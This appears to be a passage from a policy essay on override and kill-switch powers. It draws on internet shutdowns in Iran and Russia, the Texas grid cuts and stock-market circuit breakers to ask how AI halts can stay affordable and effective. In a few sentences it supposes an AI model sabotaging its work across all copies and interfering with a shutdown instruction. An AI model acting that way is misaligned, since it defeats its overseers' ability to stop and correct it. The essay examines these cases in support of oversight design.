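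These figures depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. For Russia in 2025, Rosson and Anthonio list 19 and Top10VPN lists 57, while Carnegie Politika (2025) reports about 2,000 cuts to mobile internet a month. The cost estimates are also inconsistent. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites an estimate of nearly 750 million roubles (about $9 million) for each hour without mobile internet in one region. If each of the 2,000 monthly cuts had covered a whole region for only an hour, the total would have been about $18 billion a month, more than Top10VPN's figure for Russia for the whole year. Presumably most cuts covered much less than a region, or the hourly estimate is far too high.

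The totals show that governments are willing to use an expensive override repeatedly. But they count a national blackout and a blocked messaging app as one shutdown each, so they can't show whether partial shutdowns are replacing complete ones. The histories of Iran and Russia are more useful for that.

### Iran's shutdowns

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) traces the first four shutdowns below. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measures the last two.

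| Shutdown | What the authorities cut | What kept working | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, protests | Nearly everything, mobile and fixed | Limited access, mostly to domestic services | About 6 days |
| September 2022, protests | Mobile internet, at night | Fixed lines | About 100 hours over 2 weeks |
| June 2025, war with Israel | About 90% of international traffic | Selected domestic services | 1 to 2 weeks |
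| January 2026, protests | Foreign internet, and at first domestic services and landlines too | Almost nothing at first | 17 days |
| March to May 2026, war | Foreign internet, for most people | Domestic services, and foreign access for chosen users | 86 days |

The 2022 curfews are the clearest sign that a government will choose a partial halt to limit the damage. Aceto and colleagues say that the authorities left fixed lines on to reduce the economic and political damage of a full blackout. But in January 2026, facing mass protests, the government cut off its own domestic network and even the privileged SIM cards that normally keep working during a shutdown. A holder of override powers who is frightened enough will apparently still order something close to a complete halt, at least for a few days.

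The spring shutdown was less complete and lasted five times as long. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses perhaps twice that, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). At that rate, direct losses over 86 days would total about $3 billion.

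The exemptions multiplied as those losses mounted. Senior officials have SIM cards that reach the global internet, and under pressure the government extended them to some professions. Reuters (2026) reported that in late April Iran's top security body approved a scheme called "Internet Pro" to help businesses survive. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users in the country. He found that in the first week or two, fairly free access seemed limited to journalists and people with institutional connections. Some businesses later got access at fixed places and times, often through a chamber of commerce.

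Access also spread beyond those who were exempt. Sellers charged 40 to 50 times the earlier price per gigabyte for connection settings that reached the open internet, and Payande suspects that the traffic ran through a small number of controlled gateways. If he is right, the exemptions created a black market in the access that the government was trying to block.

Iran's authorities called the spring shutdown a military necessity, and cutting foreign connections may well have hindered some cyberattacks. But that doesn't explain all the exemptions, since letting officials post on X does nothing to prevent a cyberattack. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found that approved accounts kept posting steadily on X as supposed voices of the nation while most of the nation was offline.

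### Russia's approved list

ISDP's *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* traces Russia's first documented internet restrictions to outlying regions, including the North Caucasus during unrest there. Since May 2025 the authorities have cut mobile internet across the country. They say this hinders Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile phone masts to navigate. In September 2025 they added a "whitelist" of approved services that keep working during a cut. The list began with 57 websites. Kommersant reported the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, as saying that by November 2026 it had more than 900 services and had nearly reached the limit of what mobile operators could handle.

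Russia's emergency restrictions on mobile internet have become routine. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) cites an analysis of about a billion mobile sessions, which found that only 30.5% of sessions in central Russia ran without restriction in July. The figure was about 49% in Moscow and about 12% in Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, which border Ukraine.

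Over six months, access improved slightly in the capital but collapsed in border regions. There are two possible explanations for this difference. Border regions face more drones, so shutdowns aimed at the danger would affect them more. They also have less influence than the capital. The session data can't be used to separate these explanations. Even in central Moscow, mobile internet was off for nearly three weeks in March.

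Other evidence points more clearly to selective use. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports internet cuts as far from the front as Omsk, in Siberia, and says that drone strikes continue in the south despite the cuts. In February the lower house of parliament passed a bill that lets the security service, the FSB, demand that operators shut down mobile communications. Before the final vote, legislators removed the requirement of a security threat.

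The whitelist also gives officials leverage over companies. According to Mediazona, banks that refused to install FSB interception equipment were removed from it. In March the ministry told more than twenty large internet companies to block customers who use VPNs or risk removal too. Neither demand is related to drones. Aris reports that the ministry publishes no single register and no clear criteria, and OSW reports that interest groups lobbied over who should be included.

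Sergey Anokhin, who runs the mobile operator VimpelCom, proposed a narrower halt in which subscribers would keep full access if their operator could confidently identify them as people and not drone software. This would target the stated danger directly, and it would also take away the ministry's power to decide which companies stay online.

### How do domestic substitutes make a shutdown cheaper?

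OSW writes that when Russia cut off selected regions in 2018 and 2019, the cuts paralysed other parts of the country's online infrastructure. A whitelist avoids much of this disruption, but only if the services people need most can run without foreign servers. Iran solved this problem by building its National Information Network, which carries domestic traffic even when the country is disconnected from the rest of the world. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka call the network the foundation for long shutdowns, although they measured Iran's connections from outside and could not observe the domestic network. It kept government and essential services running, but users complained to Associated Press that it was slow and heavily censored.

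In the earlier formula for halting cost, a domestic substitute raises f, the share of the lost value that a fallback delivers. Suppose cutting off everything would do $100 million of harm a day, and domestic services preserve two-thirds of the value. A government prepared to accept $1 billion of harm can then keep the foreign internet off for 30 days instead of 10. Each day does less harm, but the total is the same. Iran's 17-day and 86-day shutdowns fit this pattern, although the war may explain the difference just as well.

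Russia used more limited measures against individual foreign companies. In March 2024, YouTube had 96 million monthly users there, more than any Russian platform. The authorities never formally banned it, and OSW writes that they most likely feared the public reaction. Instead, they slowed it down, first on computers and televisions and then on phones. By February 2025, its traffic had fallen by 80%, and VKontakte, a domestic social network that also offers video, had overtaken it in users.

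The substitutes were neither good nor cheap. OSW considers them the weakest part of the Kremlin's plan, and VK, the company behind VKontakte, lost nearly 95 billion roubles in 2024, or over $1 billion. Russia's leaders were willing to accept these drawbacks because having a fallback made the next cut easier. Safety regulators want fallbacks for the same reason, since a fallback makes an override more usable whatever the holder's motives.

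### What is collateral freedom?

Collateral freedom is the tactic of hosting banned material on services that are too valuable to block. A banned news site might share a cloud company's addresses with online shops and banks. A censor who blocks those addresses also blocks the shops and banks, so the tactic raises the halting cost by design.

The messaging app Telegram made the best-known use of it. When Russia tried to block the app in April 2018, Telegram's engineers kept moving it between addresses that belonged to big cloud companies. The censorship agency, Roskomnadzor, blacklisted millions of addresses at Amazon, Hetzner and others. Unrelated services failed, including some internet-connected water boilers, according to Mediazona, but Telegram kept working. The government dropped the ban in June 2020.

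Roskomnadzor did block essential services, at least for a while, although people often cite this case as proof that a government won't. The larger problem was that the block didn't work. In the terms of the decision rule, C was high and e was close to zero, and no government benefits from causing that much disruption with almost no effect on its target.

Russia has since changed both. Under a 2019 law, it installed filtering equipment at every internet provider, which raised e and lowered C. The equipment recognises an app by the pattern of its traffic, so Roskomnadzor can slow or block Telegram without disrupting the shops that share its addresses. The state also promoted its own messenger, Max, and has required new phones to come with it preinstalled since September 2025. Roskomnadzor began restricting Telegram again in August 2025 by blocking its voice calls, and by October it had partly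 blocked the app. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) accused the authorities of coercing Telegram's users onto the state-approved app. Roskomnadzor tightened the restrictions in February 2026, when Telegram had more than 95 million users in the country, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026). It did so even though the state's own people depended on Telegram. Members of parliament used it to reach voters, and the army had told units in Ukraine not to use Max because it was insecure.

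The tactic also depends on innocent services staying next to banned ones, which the companies involved may not want. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that blocking the addresses of commonly banned sites would do little or no damage to other websites, perhaps because hosting companies had become unwilling to house banned sites beside ordinary ones. Governments can also force the separation. In August 2026 Russia's digital ministry asked hosting companies to move whitelisted services to separate blocks of addresses so that nobody else could hide among them, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

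Most of a censor's target may also be somewhere that can be blocked with little collateral damage. Snowflake helps people evade censorship by routing their traffic through thousands of volunteers' computers. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) found that more than 80% of the volunteers were on ordinary internet providers' networks, and that blocking those networks would affect fewer than 10% of popular websites. Hosting companies' networks held fewer than 15% of the volunteers but more than 80% of the websites. A censor could therefore leave the hosting companies alone and still disrupt most of Snowflake. Blocking the ordinary providers would do other harm, for instance to services that connect people's computers directly.

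Collateral freedom works best against a censor who must block everything or nothing. *Censorship Resistance* (2014) warned that defenders tend to assume the censor faces this choice, and that the assumption limits them when the censor is content with partial blocking. In 2025 Russia partially blocked Cloudflare, an American company that a large share of Western websites rely on. Russian filters let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of a page, so the sites were technically reachable but practically unusable. Top10VPN puts the cost at $3.73 billion, though it calls this a high-level approximation.

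An AI company could gain something like collateral freedom without intending to. If the same model and accounts handle both hospital records and a dangerous capability, an official can't stop one without stopping the other. The Telegram case suggests this protection can last for years, until whoever holds the override power learns to separate the two uses.

### The Texas power cuts of February 2021

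Governments that shut down the internet often have bad motives, so it helps to compare a case in which the holder of the override power plainly acted in good faith. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold drove up demand for electricity in Texas while power stations and their gas supplies froze. An American grid must stay very close to 60 cycles a second, and it slows down when demand exceeds supply. If the Texas grid had stayed below 59.4 cycles for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected automatically to prevent damage. It stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, so it was less than five minutes from a total collapse that could have left the state without power for weeks.

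The grid operator, ERCOT, prevented this by ordering local utilities to cut off customers. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts, the largest deliberate reduction of its kind in American history. More than 4 million homes and businesses lost power, many for days. The state later counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold, although not all of the victims had lost electricity.

ERCOT's halt passes the tests above. The utilities spared hospitals and other critical users, ERCOT gained nothing from the choice of whom to cut, and the grid recovered. The cuts still did avoidable damage because the priority lists left out many gas facilities. Gas companies had to apply for protection, and many never did, so utilities cut power to equipment that was producing and moving gas for power stations. This reduced the supply of electricity further. The federal inquiry attributed about a fifth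 of the fall in gas production to power losses at gas facilities, though storm damage to power lines caused some of those losses. A few gas sites had joined a scheme that paid them to be switched off in an emergency.

The burden was also uneven. Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that no one would be without power for long, but they had to cut so much that almost every unprotected line was already off, leaving too few to rotate. Homes that shared a line with a hospital kept their power, as did empty offices in city centres. Researchers who compared satellite images of the lights at night found that areas with many minority residents were about four times as likely to lose power as mostly white ones. Officials need not have intended this, since an exemption list can favour some people simply because of how engineers laid out the network decades earlier.

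### What would a partial halt of an AI system look like?

An official could cut off certain accounts, disable one capability, or shut a model down only in some countries. The American kill switch bill allows both narrow and broad orders but doesn't settle which to choose. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear what a kill switch would shut off and when that would be justified.

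A partial halt can leave the dangerous system running. Whether exemptions are safe depends on where the danger comes from. If criminals are misusing a model through ordinary consumer accounts, hospitals can keep their access with little risk. But if the model itself has begun to sabotage its work, every copy may behave the same way, and the copies in hospitals and power stations, which the holder of the override power most wants to spare, could do the most harm.

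Exempt accounts would also attract thieves, because after a halt a hospital's login might be one of the few ways to reach a powerful hacking model. Iran's black market suggests that people would pay a great deal for such a login. A holder who exempts 500 organisations has to trust the security of every one of them.

As in Texas, the holder's list of essential users may be wrong. An official might spare a power company's own AI account but cut off a small supplier whose software schedules the company's repairs. The Texas gas companies at least knew that they supplied power stations, whereas firms often don't know which of their suppliers use a particular model.

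A partial halt can also move the burden to people without influence. Suppose a full halt would do $300 billion of harm, $240 billion of it to 100 large customers. Exempting them leaves $60 billion of harm, spread over millions of small firms and individuals who have no lobbyists. If the large customers were also the source of four-fifths of the danger, exempting them would cut the chance of averting the catastrophe from 60% to 12%. The holder would then face less opposition but have no better reason to act, because the halting threshold would still be 25%, as it was for the full halt.

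Finally, a partial halt is a more believable threat than a full one. A government would hesitate to switch off a model its own economy depends on, but cutting off one company or foreign country may do its own voters almost no harm. Russia's treatment of its banks shows how an official can turn a place on an approved list into a bargaining tool. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had some of the same features, since it was aimed at foreigners and some partners kept an earlier model. Domestic substitutes would make such threats more believable, because a country with good models of its own could cut off a foreign one with little disruption, even if the foreign model were safer.

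### Are narrow halts just the proportionate ones?

A good objection to the claim that override powers become unusable is that officials can use them selectively. Stopping only what needs stopping is a proper use of the power, and an official who could only stop everything at once would usually not act. In June 2025 Jordan blocked messaging apps to prevent cheating in school exams, for no more than 90 minutes at a time and only from a few phone masts near exam centres. Top10VPN found the effect too small to include in its cost estimates. Other governments have cut off internet access for whole populations for the same purpose. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident, but accept that a serious incident may justify a broader one.

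The important words in that advice are "will halt the incident", because a measure that doesn't stop the danger has only the advantage of being less disruptive. During an emergency, the holder may not know in advance whether a narrow halt will be enough, so it is natural to try one first and widen it if necessary. Whether this is wise depends on how fast the incident is developing.

Suppose the catastrophe is certain unless someone stops it. A full halt costs $300 billion and has a 60% chance of success, for an expected net benefit of $900 billion. A narrow halt costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance. If the holder tries the narrow halt first and orders the full halt only if it fails, the expected net benefit rises to $1,110 billion, assuming the holder can see at once whether the narrow halt worked and loses nothing by the delay. But if the delay cuts the full halt's chance of success to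 30%, the expected net benefit of starting narrow falls to $630 billion, and the holder should have ordered the full halt immediately. Starting narrow is better only if the full halt would still have more than about a 47% chance of success after the delay.

A narrow halt is usually the better first step when a danger develops slowly, but when it develops quickly, trying one can use up the time in which a full halt would have worked. Override holders who fear the harm a full halt would cause also have a strong incentive to believe that the danger is slow.

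Some selective use may be tolerable. If a minister can win support for a halt only by sparing an ally, and the ally accounts for little of the danger, an unfair halt is better for society than none. But the bargain gets worse with each further exemption. Russia's approved list grew from 57 websites to more than 900 services in 14 months, and unapproved sites soon began to hide among the approved ones.

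## What design keeps halting affordable?

If a full halt did less harm, whoever holds the power to order one would have less reason to leave a dangerous system running or to exempt the wrong users. Much of that harm depends on choices that providers, customers and lawmakers make years earlier. A halt is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(eH), so a design can help by lowering C, the harm the halt does, or by raising e, the chance that the halt averts the catastrophe. Other designs change neither C nor e but make the holder more likely to follow this rule.

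In the invented example, p is 8.7% after one alarm, and a halt is worthwhile only if it costs less than $104 billion. Suppose that 10,000 organisations use one model for a function worth $1 million a day to each. Their fallbacks deliver half of that value, full service takes 30 days to return, and each halted function stops another of equal value. By the earlier formula, a halt costs $300 billion, almost three times the limit.

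### Which preparations lower the cost?

The simplest fallback is an older version of the same model. The provider decides in advance which version will take over each function, tests it on that work, and redirects customers' requests to it when a halt begins. Suppose a company uses the newest model to watch its network for intruders, and the provider learns that copies of that model are helping to plan an attack. The provider could send the company's requests to the previous model within minutes, while the company calls in human analysts to check the results. This needs little spare hardware, because the old model can run on the chips that the halted model was using. The main costs are maintaining the old model and adapting customers' software to it.

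The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the best evidence that returning customers to an older model can work, since developers who went back to Opus 4.8 showed no clear drop in merged work. But they had used Fable 5 for only three days. After three years, they might have built products that wouldn't work with the older model, so a provider would have to repeat its tests as customers found new uses.

A second supplier helps when a whole AI company has to stop, or when a government cuts off a country. After the June 2026 order, banks outside the United States began looking for more AI suppliers because they feared another abrupt withdrawal, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that British regulators also sharpened their warnings about AI. The halt did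 little damage, but it led some customers to prepare for a worse one. A second contract isn't enough on its own, because the customer also has to test its work on both models and the second supplier may be overloaded.

Staff who keep practising without AI are a fallback that no flaw in an AI model can disable, but it is unclear how much practice they need. The Polish colonoscopy centres used AI only on some days, and doctors' unaided detection rate still fell. If AI helps doctors find growths, practice days also mean worse care for the patients who come on those days.

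A list of dependencies shows operators which connected tools need a way to continue without the model, though it doesn't provide one. Thapa and colleagues recommend an "AI bill of materials", which records the AI components inside a product. Many organisations would struggle to write one. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) reports that the American congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that nobody can see the AI agents running in the country's networks or verify who built them. Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for controlling such agents.

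Limiting reliance on AI systems keeps the harm from halting them from growing. An operator can restrict what a model may do on its own and keep a way to undo its actions, which Thapa and colleagues call "bounded deployment". A regulator could also cap the share of a sector that relies on one model. Either limit gives up some of the benefit of AI every day to make a rare halt less harmful, and nobody has measured whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

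### Do financial rules already require this?

Banks and insurers have the most developed duties of this kind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover supplier failure, declining service quality, disruption and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave without interrupting or worsening its own service to clients.

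According to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, a firm must in practice show that it can end or move a service before the function that depends on it has been down too long. DORA sets no universal deadline, and many firms' programmes don't show that service would continue during the move. Lawyers often finish their part early and leave operations staff with an unworkable timetable.

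The law has also produced a list of suppliers that a whole sector depends on. Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and European regulators used these registers to identify the most important suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They named 19 companies, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as cloud, data centre, network and financial technology providers. A register of contracts doesn't include AI that employees use without approval.

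British rules require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can suffer before customers or markets are intolerably harmed. Firms must then show that they could stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The limit applies whatever causes the disruption, so it comes close to capping the disruption that halting a system could cause.

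Britain has also begun to oversee the suppliers themselves. Since 13 July 2026, regulators have supervised Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties" (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). These companies must assess themselves every year, and from 2027 financial firms must report in more detail which suppliers they rely on (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). None of the four is an AI laboratory like OpenAI or Anthropic, although all sell access to AI models. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to come under the regime by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

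These rules might not help if a government halted several AI providers at once. DORA's list of risks looks broad enough to cover an ordered halt, but firms write a separate plan for each contract. A bank that uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI could plan to replace each with the other. Each plan would look sound on its own, but neither would work if both companies had to stop. The British tolerance is better suited to this case, but each firm chooses its own scenarios and may not consider a simultaneous halt plausible. Supervision of the cloud companies covers only the resilience of their services to the financial sector, so it could even give them another reason not to switch anything off, because their regulator would judge them by whether they stay online.

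Supervisors have so far focused more on attacks that use AI than on the loss of AI. The European Central Bank asked large banks for plans by 31 October 2026 to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the ECB and the Bank of England are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A bank that can recover from an attack already has some of what it would need in a halt, such as backups and manual procedures. But many banks could not even halt their own AI. In a survey by the software company Wolters Kluwer, 72% of banks lacked a kill switch for AI models, according to Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026).

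### How can a halt become narrower and more effective?

A provider can slow a model down before shutting it off. At a tenth of normal speed, an attack that needs a million requests takes ten times as long, while a hospital with priority can continue urgent work. Officials also learn who depends on the model, because those users will complain first. Throttling does little against a danger that needs only one request, such as an instruction to open the wrong valve at a chemical plant.

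If an AI system's functions can be shut down separately, whoever holds the override power can stop the dangerous ones and leave the rest running. A provider might run its model for hospitals on separate accounts and servers, with hacking abilities disabled, so that an order against the general version doesn't affect it. Running separate versions costs more and gives the holder of the power more opportunities for favouritism.

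Outsiders can't yet enforce such precise halts. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready 35 measures are for use by governments that might not trust a developer. They found no technical obstacle to restricting AI at the level of a whole data centre. But they gave their lowest rating, for measures without a working prototype, to controls built into chips and to software that would monitor or restrict particular uses. A willing developer can already suspend one account or disable one capability, so for now a narrow halt depends on the developer's cooperation, and a government acting alone has mostly broad measures.

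Some processes also need a safe state, a condition in which they can wait without doing harm. An AI-controlled drug pump could continue at the last dose a doctor approved and sound an alarm. A warehouse robot could put down its load and stop. The earlier formula leaves out this benefit because it measures harm per day, and a pump can kill a patient in minutes. Safe states also raise e, because a halt can begin at once if every device can enter a safe state on its own. If hospitals instead need six hours to wind down their use of a model, a holder who wants to protect patients will let a dangerous system run for that time.

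### Would automatic triggers help?

A rule that stops the system whenever certain conditions hold spares the holder of the override the blame and makes the threat of a halt believable, but it also stops the system on false alarms. In the example, a $300 billion halt after a single alarm would lose $196 billion on average. After alarms from two independent detectors, p is about 90% and the same halt would gain about $780 billion, so the rule should require both alarms. An enemy who learned the conditions might fake them and use the override to disrupt the country.

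American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day.

These numbers took a quarter of a century to arrive at, according to the *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) from the SEC, the American markets regulator. The first trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which in 1988 meant 12%. By July 1996, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. Exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points, but in October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading, and the industry decided that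 was too small to justify a halt. Regulators switched to percentages in 1998, with the lowest trigger at 10%. In May 2010 the market suddenly dropped 9%, which wasn't enough to halt trading, and in 2012 regulators lowered the trigger to 7%.

A fixed trigger for AI would likewise be met more often as use grows. Under the American kill switch bill, $100 million of unintended economic damage is grounds for an order. If AI did ten times as much of the economy's work, ordinary mistakes would reach that figure far more often. A trigger that rises with the system's use would avoid this, though it would also allow more damage from a widely used system.

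### The trading halts of March 2020 and January 2016

The 7% rule first halted trading in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 drove stocks down far enough to trigger it four times in eight trading days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, gives the time of each halt.

| Date | When the index had fallen 7% | Fall by the end of the day |
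|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the market opened | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. Each time, more than 9,000 shares and other securities stopped trading promptly, and all of them reopened within half an hour of the halt ending. About 5,000 trades in options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, still went through, and the exchanges cancelled them.

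It is less certain whether the halts calmed traders. The working group concluded that they had, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC considered the evidence inconclusive, because prices normally become steadier after the first minutes of the day and three of the halts came so early that there was hardly any earlier trading to compare. It accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

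China's experience was much worse. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market triggered both on the first trading day, Monday 4 January, and again that Thursday. On Thursday, the fall reached 7% one minute after trading resumed from the first halt, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*. The market had been open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman said that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one.

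Many investors believe in what economists call the magnet effect, in which an approaching trading halt speeds up selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this could happen. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever the news, so they become less willing to hold shares as one approaches. Prices then have to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. The researchers also examined futures contracts on the S&P 500, an American share index, from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, price swings and trading increased as the market neared the level that triggers a halt, and the swings grew faster the closer it got.

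This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because a market that has lost 6% in a day is in trouble with or without a circuit breaker. The S&P 500 fell that far on only five days in those years, all in March 2020. The working group pointed out that on one of these days the index fell 6.07% and then recovered, and on another it fell 12.18% without reaching the next trigger at 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell. But both groups represent exchanges, which had an interest in showing that their rules work, and a handful of days is too few to settle the question either way.

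The evidence for a magnet effect is stronger where triggers are tight. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that rose to their own daily price ceilings while a market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 percentage points of its circuit breaker. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the January 2016 halts delayed the market's search for a realistic price and added to volatility. China's market was already more volatile than America's, so a 5% fall there was less unusual.

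An AI halt could provoke a similar rush. If users know that a provider will suspend a model after its tenth serious incident, then after the ninth they will hurry to finish their work and crowd onto rival services. Advance warning therefore lowers C, because honest users can prepare, but it may also lower e, because criminals will hurry too.

The Chinese failure suggests leaving a wide gap between one step and the next, so that the first has time to work. Hui Chen, one of the economists, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence that a market is malfunctioning and not rely on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, a volatility-based trigger reduces the magnet effect. For AI, a system's interference with a shutdown instruction would probably make a better trigger than a total of complaints or losses, because users could see the total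 approaching the threshold.

Trading halts are weaker evidence about whether society could tolerate a halt of AI, because stock markets already close every evening and a buyer can usually wait 15 minutes. Many AI services run continuously, and some of their users can't wait.

### What can a short halt achieve?

A short halt with a fixed end gives the holder time to investigate, so a single alarm can justify one even when it could not justify a long halt. In the example, a three-day halt costs $30 billion and a 30-day halt costs $300 billion. Suppose the holder halts the model for three days after one alarm, runs the second detector during that time, and extends the halt to 30 days only if that detector also raises the alarm. The chance of a second alarm is about 9%, so the expected cost is about $55 billion. The expected benefit is $99 billion, which leaves a net gain of about $44 billion.

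The holder could instead leave the model running during the test. That would gain about $72 billion if the delay did no harm, but less if the danger grew in the meantime. The short halt is better if waiting would cut a full halt's chance of success from 60% to below about 43%, so it suits dangers that develop over hours or days.

The end date has to be believable, or customers will react as if the halt were permanent. The safest order lapses automatically unless somebody renews it. Japan's reactors had the opposite default, staying off until somebody approved a restart, and most were off for years.

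### Do rehearsals and compensation help?

Rehearsals raise the highest cost at which a halt is still worthwhile for the holder. In the earlier example, neglecting a five-step procedure cut a halt's chance of averting the catastrophe from 60% to about 25%. After one alarm, that limit would then fall from $104 billion to about $44 billion. Regular drills that prevented this decline would help as much as preparations that more than halved C.

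American exchanges hold industry-wide tests of their circuit breakers four times a year. They planned a Saturday test in June 2019 that would be the first to cover reopening on the day after a 20% fall. While preparing, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, they discovered that the main exchanges had different plans for the next morning and that one data system would have rejected the day's closing prices. They fixed both problems and tested the new reopening procedure successfully in September 2020. Both problems concerned the restart, which people who plan a halt can easily forget. No 20% fall has occurred, so without the drill the problems would have stayed hidden until the first one.

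Since 2022, exchanges have had to take part in every such test and to report on any real halt within six months. AI providers don't close on Saturdays as exchanges do, so a rehearsal would interrupt their customers. In the example, a one-hour rehearsal with all customers would cost about $400 million. A rehearsal with 1% of them would cost about $4 million and might reveal most of the faults.

Compensation reduces the holder's fear of blame. It doesn't reduce C, because it only moves the loss from users to taxpayers. Suppose the public blames the holder for the whole cost of a halt but gives credit for only a tenth of the harm averted. After one alarm, the holder will order a halt only if it costs less than about $10 billion. If compensation removed four-fifths of the blame, that limit would rise to $52 billion.

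Like a bailout, compensation for losses discourages operators from maintaining fallbacks. A government can avoid this by paying operators to have a fallback ready instead. In the earlier example, a fallback was worth $9.4 billion to society, but the operator expected to be $2.5 billion worse off with one. A payment slightly above $2.5 billion, made only after the fallback passed a test, would persuade the operator to maintain it.

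### Which measures are enough?

The table shows how the preparations would affect the $300 billion halt. The effects are invented, like the rest of the example, but they illustrate how the preparations combine.

| Preparation | Assumed effect | Halting cost | Is one alarm enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $300bn | No |
| Staff keep practising | Fallbacks deliver 60% of the value, up from 50% | $240bn | No |
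| Connected tools can run without the model | Each halted function stops others worth a fifth as much | $180bn | No |
| A limit on reliance | Only 5,000 organisations use the model | $150bn | No |
| An older model is ready | Fallbacks deliver 80% | $120bn | No |
| Tested exit plans | Full service returns in 10 days, down from 30 | $100bn | Only just |
| A second supplier is ready for everyone | Fallbacks deliver 90% | $60bn | Yes |
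| Practice, connected tools and a limit on reliance | As above | $72bn | Yes |
| An older model and connected tools | As above | $72bn | Yes |
| An older model, connected tools and tested exit plans | As above | $24bn | Yes |

Only two of the preparations keep halting affordable on their own, and one of them barely does. But the effects of different preparations multiply, so a few modest measures together can do as much as one ambitious measure. At a cost of $24 billion, a halt would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 2%.

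The cheapest of these packages is also worth paying for, up to about $80,000 a year for each of the 10,000 organisations. After an alarm, a $24 billion halt has an expected net benefit of $80 billion. The chance of an alarm over ten years is about 10%, so the package is worth about $8 billion a decade. Each organisation's $80,000 a year would pay for an occasional test but not for a spare workforce.

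Raising the fallback from 50% to 80% of the function's value saves an organisation $300,000 for every day that the model is down for any reason. If ordinary outages take up one day a year, they justify nearly four times as much spending on the fallback as the prospect of an emergency halt does. A regulator would therefore do well to present fallbacks as protection against outages, which managers have already experienced.

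### What could go wrong with these designs?

Managers cut spare capacity when budgets tighten, as the American government did when it closed the ground-based backup for GPS. A fallback is safer from cuts if people use it. An organisation could run on the older model for one day a year, which would cost $200,000 in the example. It would find out what no longer works, and managers would stop seeing the fallback as waste. A legal duty to pass a test gives them another reason to keep it.

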